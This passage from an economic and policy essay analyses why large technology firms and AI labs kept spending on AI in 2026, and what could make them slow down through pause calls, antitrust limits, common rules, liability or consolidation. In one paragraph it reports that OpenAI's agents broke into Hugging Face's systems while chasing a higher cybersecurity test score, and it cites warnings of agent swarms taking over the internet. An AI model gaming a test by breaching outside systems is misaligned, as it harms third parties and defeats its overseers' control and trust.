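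Normally, each extra machine earns less than the last, so a building boom soon lowers its own returns. In Caballero's model, AI can do workers' jobs, so adding AI is like adding workers, and the return on capital stays flat over a long stretch. It starts to fall only when companies run into limits on data, computing or their own organisation.

Interest rates do the rest. Workers in the model spend everything they earn, while owners of capital spend

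κ × W^φ

where W is their wealth, κ is a constant and φ is between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, owners who become four times as rich spend only twice as much and save the rest. As AI shifts income from workers to owners, savings become plentiful and interest rates fall. Investors will then pay more for the same stream of profit.

Companies decide how much to build by looking at q, which is the market value of their capital divided by the cost of replacing it. The stock of capital grows each year by

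ψ × ln(q) − δ

where δ is the rate at which equipment wears out and ψ measures how strongly investment responds to valuations. If δ is 5% and ψ is 0.5, the stock stays constant when q is about 1.11. It grows by 8% a year when q is 1.3 and shrinks by 5% a year when q is 1.

If investors become optimistic and q jumps, companies build and AI spreads. Owners get richer and save more, which lowers interest rates. Eventually the economy has enough capital and low enough rates to justify what investors paid at the start. But if investors lose confidence halfway, q drops, building stops and the economy slides back to where it began, so the pessimists also turn out to be right. Caballero expects interest rates to stay high early in such a boom, so high rates today are not evidence against it.

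The model works only if expanding is moderately difficult. If companies could add capital at almost no extra cost, q would never rise far enough to produce the boom. If expansion were very difficult, the boom would require implausibly high valuations.

Nobody in Caballero's model economy wants control, copies a rival or fears regret. Even so, a leader could be right both to call the boom fragile and to keep building, which makes the bubble warnings of 2025 less puzzling. Caballero calls the model "a possibility argument" and does not claim that today's valuations fit it. The model also describes a whole economy, so it can't explain why one company spends more than another.

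The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than good projects tend to expand anyway, because they would rather run a bigger company than return the money to shareholders. The large technology companies seemed prone to this a few years ago, when they generated far more cash than they could invest.

By 2026, however, they had little spare cash left. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Jim Fontanelli, an analyst at Arete Research, expects the four largest builders to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses will generate. The gap could be larger, since the four companies may spend $1.7 trillion in 2026 and 2027 alone. Microsoft even returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in the third quarter. Spare cash may have helped start the build-out, but it can't be what keeps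 it going, because spending sped up as the cash ran out.

### What each explanation predicts

Four explanations remain for the spending that signed orders don't clearly cover: fear of losing control to a rival, herd behaviour, fear of missing out, and a simple expectation that more customers will come. They predict different conduct in at least four situations:

| | Control | Herd behaviour | Fear of missing out | Customer demand |
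|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's share price falls | Keeps spending if it can still raise money | Cuts, once investors punish its rivals too | Cuts somewhat, because there is less to miss | Keeps spending while orders last |
| A rival cuts back | Tries to pull ahead | Cuts too | Cuts too | Takes the rival's customers |
| Someone offers a stake without votes | Doesn't accept it as a substitute for its own system | Accepts if others do | Accepts, and builds less | Accepts if orders come with it |
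| Founder control | Founders spend more | Hired executives follow one another more closely | Little difference | No difference |

Some of these predictions are only tendencies. In the earlier four-firm contest, a firm whose rivals all held back did best by spending somewhat less than in a full race, but far more than any rival. A leader who wants control might therefore respond to a rival's spending cut by also spending less, while still pulling ahead.

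The control column also fits a company that wants only profit and expects one winner to take most of it. Only the row about founders comes close to distinguishing a desire for power from a desire for money, but founders may also spend more because they are more optimistic or because nobody can remove them.

### Meta after its shares fell

Meta published its third-quarter results on October 21, 2026. Its shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), but closed down 7% the next day. Phillips attributes the fall to investors' growing concern about data-centre spending. A New Mexico court had also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over a privacy scandal, but this probably wasn't the main cause, because the news came out before the after-hours rise.

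Meta had just raised the bottom of its spending range for the year and said, "We expect to continue investing aggressively." On October 26, it announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling stock, about $60 billion of it in new non-voting shares (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*). It had not issued new stock since 2013.

Meta set its spending range before its shares fell, so the range can't have been a response to the fall. It went ahead with the stock sale after the fall, but it had created the non-voting shares a week earlier and must have been preparing the sale for some time. This timing weakens the impression of a founder who wants to win and is using his voting control to ignore investors.

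The fall also added little to the cost of building. Meta first offered $22.5 billion of ordinary Class A shares, then raised this to $25 billion within two days, selling 40 million shares at $625 each, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026). At a price 7% higher, it could have raised the same amount by selling about 37.4 million shares, or 2.6 million fewer. A leader with a purely commercial plan would be unlikely to abandon it over that difference.

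Some investors sold Meta stock on October 22, but others were still willing to fund the company and, a few days later, bought more stock than it had first offered. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which supply chips, had also expressed interest in buying Meta's shares, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom could buy Meta shares* (2026). If they bought shares, companies that profit from Meta's spending would be paying for part of it.

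Meta's non-voting shares are better evidence that Mark Zuckerberg wants to keep control of the company than that he fears a rival will control AI, because founders have also protected their voting power at companies whose most powerful product was advertising.

Amazon has no controlling founder. Fitzgerald observes that its results on October 29 also disappointed investors, yet it kept to its spending plans. "We can fund this plan," Andy Jassy told analysts. Amazon was therefore no more cautious than Meta, although it did have cloud customers waiting.

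### Microsoft's small reduction

Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by about 3% in October and blamed late deliveries. The evidence supports that explanation. Azure was growing faster than analysts had predicted, and Herrera describes a company straining to bring computing online. The cut therefore does not appear to be a first sign of doubt, although Microsoft's chief executive did not expect AGI soon.

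EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) cites reports by Bloomberg and CNBC that Microsoft is reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud companies. The review could mean that Microsoft is starting to pull back, but a company that badly needed the capacity would also review suppliers that delivered it late.

Microsoft lowered its spending forecast without choosing to slow down, so the cut can't show how rivals respond when a competitor holds back. None of the other three companies lowered its forecast, but they had no reason to think Microsoft had changed its mind.

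Microsoft's shares, meanwhile, rose 9% in July on strong cloud growth and steady capital expenditure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026), and more than 4% in after-hours trading on October 28. If executives mainly wanted investors' approval, they would have reason to copy Microsoft by spending steadily and showing revenue for it. Herd behaviour could therefore lead to restraint, though none of the other companies had followed Microsoft by the end of October.

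### Helping a rival to build

Amazon and Google both own large stakes in Anthropic while developing models that compete with Claude. They have agreed to very little power in return. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that carries no votes in ordinary matters and becomes voting stock only when sold to an unrelated buyer. Rijo reports that Amazon's stake may not exceed 12%.

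A leader who believed that Anthropic might soon control most future wealth would be foolish to accept these terms, and even more foolish to supply Anthropic with computing power. Amazon and Google both supply it under multi-year contracts. Amazon has $248 billion of orders from OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to AIStockWire. Selling this computing power makes good sense for a cloud company that wants orders, and some sense for a company that wants a share of whichever lab succeeds. Of all the spending evidence, it is the hardest to reconcile with the view that fear of a rival's control drives Amazon and Google.

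A defender of the argument from control can reply that Amazon and Google were never offered votes in Anthropic. Its founders plan to keep a majority on general matters, so the two companies could choose only between a stake without power and no stake. Competition authorities might also have objected to a stake with more power. And if Anthropic was going to buy its computing from somebody, refusing to sell to it would have helped another cloud company without slowing Anthropic much.

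The two companies' subsequent spending fits neither motive neatly. If they had only feared missing out, owning part of a successful lab should have reduced their need to spend, but both more than doubled their capital expenditure in a year. Much of that increase may be for the computing they promised to Anthropic, in which case the stake led them to build more because it came with an order for computing.

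### Apple's restraint

Apple has spent far less on AI infrastructure than the other large technology companies. It chose to pay for a competitor's system instead of trying to build a better one, and in January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's models would be based on Google's Gemini models.

Herd behaviour and fear of missing out should have affected Apple as much as anyone. It had the cash, its leaders read the same news, and investors and journalists criticised it for falling behind. The simplest explanation for its restraint is customer demand, since Apple sells devices and has no cloud customers asking for computing. But its leaders may also have thought AGI unlikely, or thought that several companies would sell good models and none could shut Apple out. If they believed the latter, they rejected the idea that whoever leads early would keep control of the system for good,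 and their restraint is what we would expect if the argument from control is right.

### Whether people who expect AGI spend more

If belief in AGI drives the spending, companies whose leaders talk about it should spend more than the rest. Among the four largest builders, they don't:

| | Capital expenditure, third quarter of 2026 | Change in a year | What its leaders have said |
|---|---|---|---|
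| Amazon | $78.7bn | +118% | No mention of superintelligence with the October results |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | +114% | No mention of superintelligence with the October results |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | about +30% | Satya Nadella did not expect AGI "anytime soon" in October 2025 |
| Meta | $34.9bn | +80% | Zuckerberg has argued since 2025 for building in case superintelligence comes early |

Fitzgerald counted the mentions and found none at the two companies that spend most. Meta, whose leader expects superintelligence, and Microsoft, whose leader doubted that AGI was near, had planned to invest almost the same proportion of their revenue. Meta spent 54% of its third-quarter revenue on capital expenditure and Microsoft spent 49%, but Microsoft's share would also have been 54% if it had spent the $50 billion it forecast.

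Companies that don't mention AGI to investors may still believe in it. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, whose stated aim is to build AGI, but it may think that analysts prefer to hear about cloud revenue. Nadella's remark was also a year old by then, and he may have changed his mind.

The pattern is different among the labs, whose leaders openly expect AGI and commit far more to computing relative to their companies' size. Anthropic's computing contracts are worth about ten years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, and OpenAI's nearly 15 years. Microsoft's own purchases of computing amount to about ten weeks of its revenue. But the labs are also growing much faster, they own few data centres, and computing is their main cost whatever their leaders believe. A young company with revenue growing 45% in three months would sign large contracts whatever it sold.

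Belief in AGI probably influences who founds a lab more than how much a cloud company builds. Once a lab has customers, its orders give companies with more ordinary expectations a good reason to build for it. A few people who expect AGI could therefore lead people who don't to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

### What would separate the motives

Five large technology companies and a handful of labs are too few to show much about whether belief in AGI affects spending. If the two were unrelated, a ranking of four companies by belief would still match their ranking by spending exactly one time in 24. Spending can be ranked in dollars, by growth or as a share of revenue, so an observer who tried all three could find a perfect match by luck as often as one time in eight. The companies are also not independent, because they share customers and chip suppliers and the same news moves their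 share prices. Watching them for more quarters adds less evidence than it seems to, since much of each quarter's spending follows from contracts signed long before.

Motives also differ within a company. Zuckerberg may want control while Meta's finance chief wants better advertising, and the same data centre would serve both aims.

The best evidence of a company's motives would be how it divides scarce computing between its customers and its own models. This would reveal more than another year of spending totals. A company that builds to meet demand should sell computing whenever customers will pay more for it than its own researchers can earn with it, while a leader who fears a rival's AGI should reserve it for those researchers even at a loss. Microsoft already has to make this choice because it is short of capacity and must serve both partners and its own models, but cloud companies don't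 publish how they divide their computing.

A fall in orders would also help show why companies are spending. If OpenAI or Anthropic cancelled a large contract, a company that had built for customers would cut its budget by about as much, while one racing for control would use the idle chips for training. The others' reactions would also be revealing if one of the four builders chose to cut spending while its customers were still waiting. Those that made cuts too would seem to be following the herd. Those that sped up would seem to be racing, though perhaps only to win the first company's customers.

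The most direct test of motive would be to offer a company a larger, non-voting stake in a leading lab if it stopped developing frontier models itself. A leader who feared missing out should be tempted, while one who wanted control should refuse almost any such offer. Microsoft came closest to facing this choice in its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI, in which it kept a large stake but also gained the freedom to pursue AGI on its own. That suggests a stake was not enough, but Microsoft may only have wanted to stop depending on one supplier. Its board papers would show which reason its directors discussed. Musk's lawsuit made similar documents about OpenAI's founding public, but nothing comparable is available about the budgets of 2026.

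## What would make the leaders slow down

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the heads of several frontier labs said publicly that AI was advancing too fast. They offered to take some steps alone, and others only if their rivals did the same. The split between these two kinds of offer is better evidence of their motives than another quarter of spending figures.

### The calls for a slowdown

In June, Anthropic published an essay about AI that could design its own successor. Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine, and said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

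In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. They said every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

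Amodei cited this incident in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he warned that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might take over the whole internet. He was also worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
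3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first. Altman promised within about a day that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Demis Hassabis and Satya Nadella also agreed, but Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had already disagreed (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*).

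The US government opposed a pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios. This applies the argument about control to a country instead of a company.

On September 29 the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, and Gan points out that it contains no penalties and no limit on how fast labs develop AI.

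### How much time Anthropic's delay buys

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the goals its makers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to alignment and related work, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

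Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project estimates that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

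A product that arrives six weeks late may lose customers, and Mark Zuckerberg considers even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". Anthropic may therefore have made a real commercial sacrifice that gained very little time for safety.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by about four months. The delays are this short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both are shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the danger.

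The mathematician Olle Häggström earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he judges that Amodei is offering only a slight slowdown, to 85 km/h.

### What each explanation predicted

Leaders who fear that a rival will gain control can be expected to want a rule that binds everyone and to do little to slow down on their own. Amodei's conduct fits this well. In September, he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In November, he called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

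A leader who cared only about profit would prefer a rule that bound every company, and so might one who cared only about safety. Anthropic argued in June that pausing alone would only change who was in front. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may support regulation because common constraints relieve the pressure to cut corners on safety. Finding out whether leaders fear a rival or fear AI would require offering them a safe agreement that left a competitor permanently ahead, and nobody made such an offer in 2026.

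If the leaders were a herd, they would follow the first of them to stop. They have copied Amodei's words, and OpenAI has copied his promise about evaluators, which would barely slow development. Five days after Anthropic announced its delay, it is too early to say whether rivals will delay too. Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay; Parekh's *AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

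Amodei is counting on other companies to copy Anthropic's safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of these practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and that its rivals copy this too.

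A month after the September calls, the four largest builders had barely changed their spending forecasts. The leaders had proposed to slow research, not construction, so this doesn't show that they were insincere. In Gan's model, a common rule moves computing power from research to serving customers. A cloud company with orders to fill could support such a rule and keep building.

Tan predicts that "warning shots" (disasters short of extinction) will not deter anyone, because the winner still takes everything. The Hugging Face incident partly contradicts this, since it led to a pause at OpenAI and helped to persuade Amodei. But the deterrent did not last long, as OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model, in early September.

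### Protection from danger or from competition

Cory Doctorow, a writer and critic of technology monopolies, thinks the labs are afraid of one another. In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (Doctorow, 2026), he argues that customers can switch chatbots at almost no cost, so a lab that finishes one expensive model must immediately start the next. The labs could end this cycle by agreeing not to compete, but antitrust law forbids that, and customers could turn to Chinese open-weight models that were only four months behind. A safety emergency might persuade the government to remove both obstacles.

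The motive Doctorow describes is plausible. In the earlier four-firm contest, each firm's expected profit would rise from $62.5 billion to $240 billion if all four held back.

Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that people with nothing to gain give the same warnings. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Some employees have given up money to speak. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, probably forfeiting millions of dollars in shares, because he thought the company was gambling with people's lives.

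Alexander also shows that Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before he worked in technology. In 2017, while at OpenAI, Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs to avert an arms race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent the danger to protect his company, but weaker evidence about the other leaders. A sincere person can still propose rules that suit their own firm, so the rules themselves are more revealing. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from being sued. A firm trying to protect itself would usually ask for the opposite. His proposed waiting period would also mainly delay labs with the most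 capable models, including his own.

Amodei's request to keep American export controls fits Doctorow's account better, because the controls hold back the Chinese labs that Doctorow says threaten the American ones. According to the New York legislator Alex Bores, OpenAI has tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. That looks more like an ordinary company's dislike of regulation than a plan to burden rivals.

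### Why a few chief executives can't simply agree

Only a few people run the leading American labs, and most of them say they want to slow down, but US antitrust law makes it risky for them to agree on how. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including deals between competitors to limit output. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as one of these.

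An effective pause needs firm commitments, inspections and consequences for cheating, but each of these would help prove in court that the companies had made an agreement. The court might not accept safety as a defence. Engineers once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on September 18, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one, and his policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for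 weeks. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

The labs asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks the labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). An exemption would be no easier to get in Europe, because the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 (Constantin).

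Antitrust law can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't stop a lab from slowing down by itself, and Felstead sees little legal risk in doing so. Even a lawful agreement would tempt its members to cheat. In Gan's model, a racing lab accepts a month of delay only if it cuts the hazard by much more than a month does at the pace set by the common rule. Each lab would therefore gain by secretly speeding up.

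The chief executives also depend on other people. Hassabis works for Alphabet. Altman and Amodei have promised suppliers sums that their labs can pay only if revenue keeps growing. A leader who agreed to stop would have to persuade investors, staff and creditors to accept the decision.

### A limit that binds every lab

If competition keeps the leaders racing, the obvious remedy is a common rule. Gan compares what happens when one of three labs limits its capability research with what happens when all three do. In that comparison, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if no lab limits its research.

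| Share of computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe if one lab accepts the limit | If all three do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

In the last row, the two unrestrained labs slow down from 50% of their computing to 35%, but one lab's restraint still achieves only 27% of what the common rule does.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord. If audits led every lab to raise the share of computing it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%. That would leave no computing for customers, and the risk would fall only to about 54%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%. The model does not measure how well the audits would work. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026) doubts that private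 monitoring can do much. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf notes that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties.

Congress could solve the antitrust problem by writing the limit into law, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, but the law could not bind Chinese labs. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of them, and Gan's common rule lengthens the takeoff by 51 months. A milder rule, delaying American labs by at most 12 months, would still use up the whole lead and leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

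Bessent's objection is therefore serious, but he assumes that China has already decided to race. Lifland's group wants the United States to pause its AI research at once to show China it is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American labs would resume, but only as fast as they needed to avoid losing. The two governments have at least begun to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

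Gan finds that labs would also move at the pace set by the common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead and each would face the full danger of its own research. But labs publish late and keep much private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

### Sharing the prize and paying for the damage

A government could instead change what the winner gains or risks. Tan considers a windfall clause, a binding promise to share extraordinary profits. In the earlier example of two players racing to deploy AGI, the follower would have to receive almost 49% of AGI's value to stop either player from deploying at an expected loss, leaving the winner with hardly any advantage.

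Companies may not keep promises to share windfall profits. OpenAI's old limit on investors' returns worked somewhat like a windfall clause, and OpenAI dropped it. A leader who wants control would also have little reason to slow down unless rivals agreed to share decisions about the system as well as its income.

Liability makes whoever deploys an unsafe system pay. Tan finds that the liability has to reach twice the cost of the catastrophe to one player, which is the total harm to both, or $20 trillion in the example. A player would then prefer leading to following only if AGI were worth more than $5,125 billion, instead of $125 billion.

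No AI company could pay such a sum. Anthropic's $131 billion on hand is less than 1% of it, and after an extinction there would be no court to collect it. Tan replies that liability can still deter, because a developer can't know in advance whether a failure will destroy everything or only cause damage a court can punish it for. That is a reasonable answer for companies but less convincing for the United States and China, since no court could make either of them pay. Amodei and Mowshowitz want to keep liability but think it is not enough on its own.

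### Fewer labs

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors consider consolidation because more competitors make the race more dangerous in their model. Limits on computing power have mixed effects. When there are only a few firms, extra resources can make them safer, because they can do more safety work without falling behind. Co-author Wioletta Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

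They are also more hopeful than Gan about one firm's example, and expect rivals to slow down if a company can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's model, when one of three equal labs takes a small step towards caution, its rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the business each lab would keep anyway, but speed up if it is worth less.

In Gan's model, consolidation works very well if it leaves only one lab. That lab would have nobody to beat and would bear all the danger it created, so it would choose the same pace as under the common rule. But foreign labs would still be racing, and the single lab's owner would have the sole control that the other leaders say they fear. Those leaders would have strong reason to fight over who the owner should be, as OpenAI's founders did in 2017.

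A government-sponsored lab that put safety first might avoid handing that power to a founder. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors think it could also encourage private competitors to be more careful. But if it pulled far ahead of them, the government running it would control the system, and other governments would have the same reason to race that Bessent gave.
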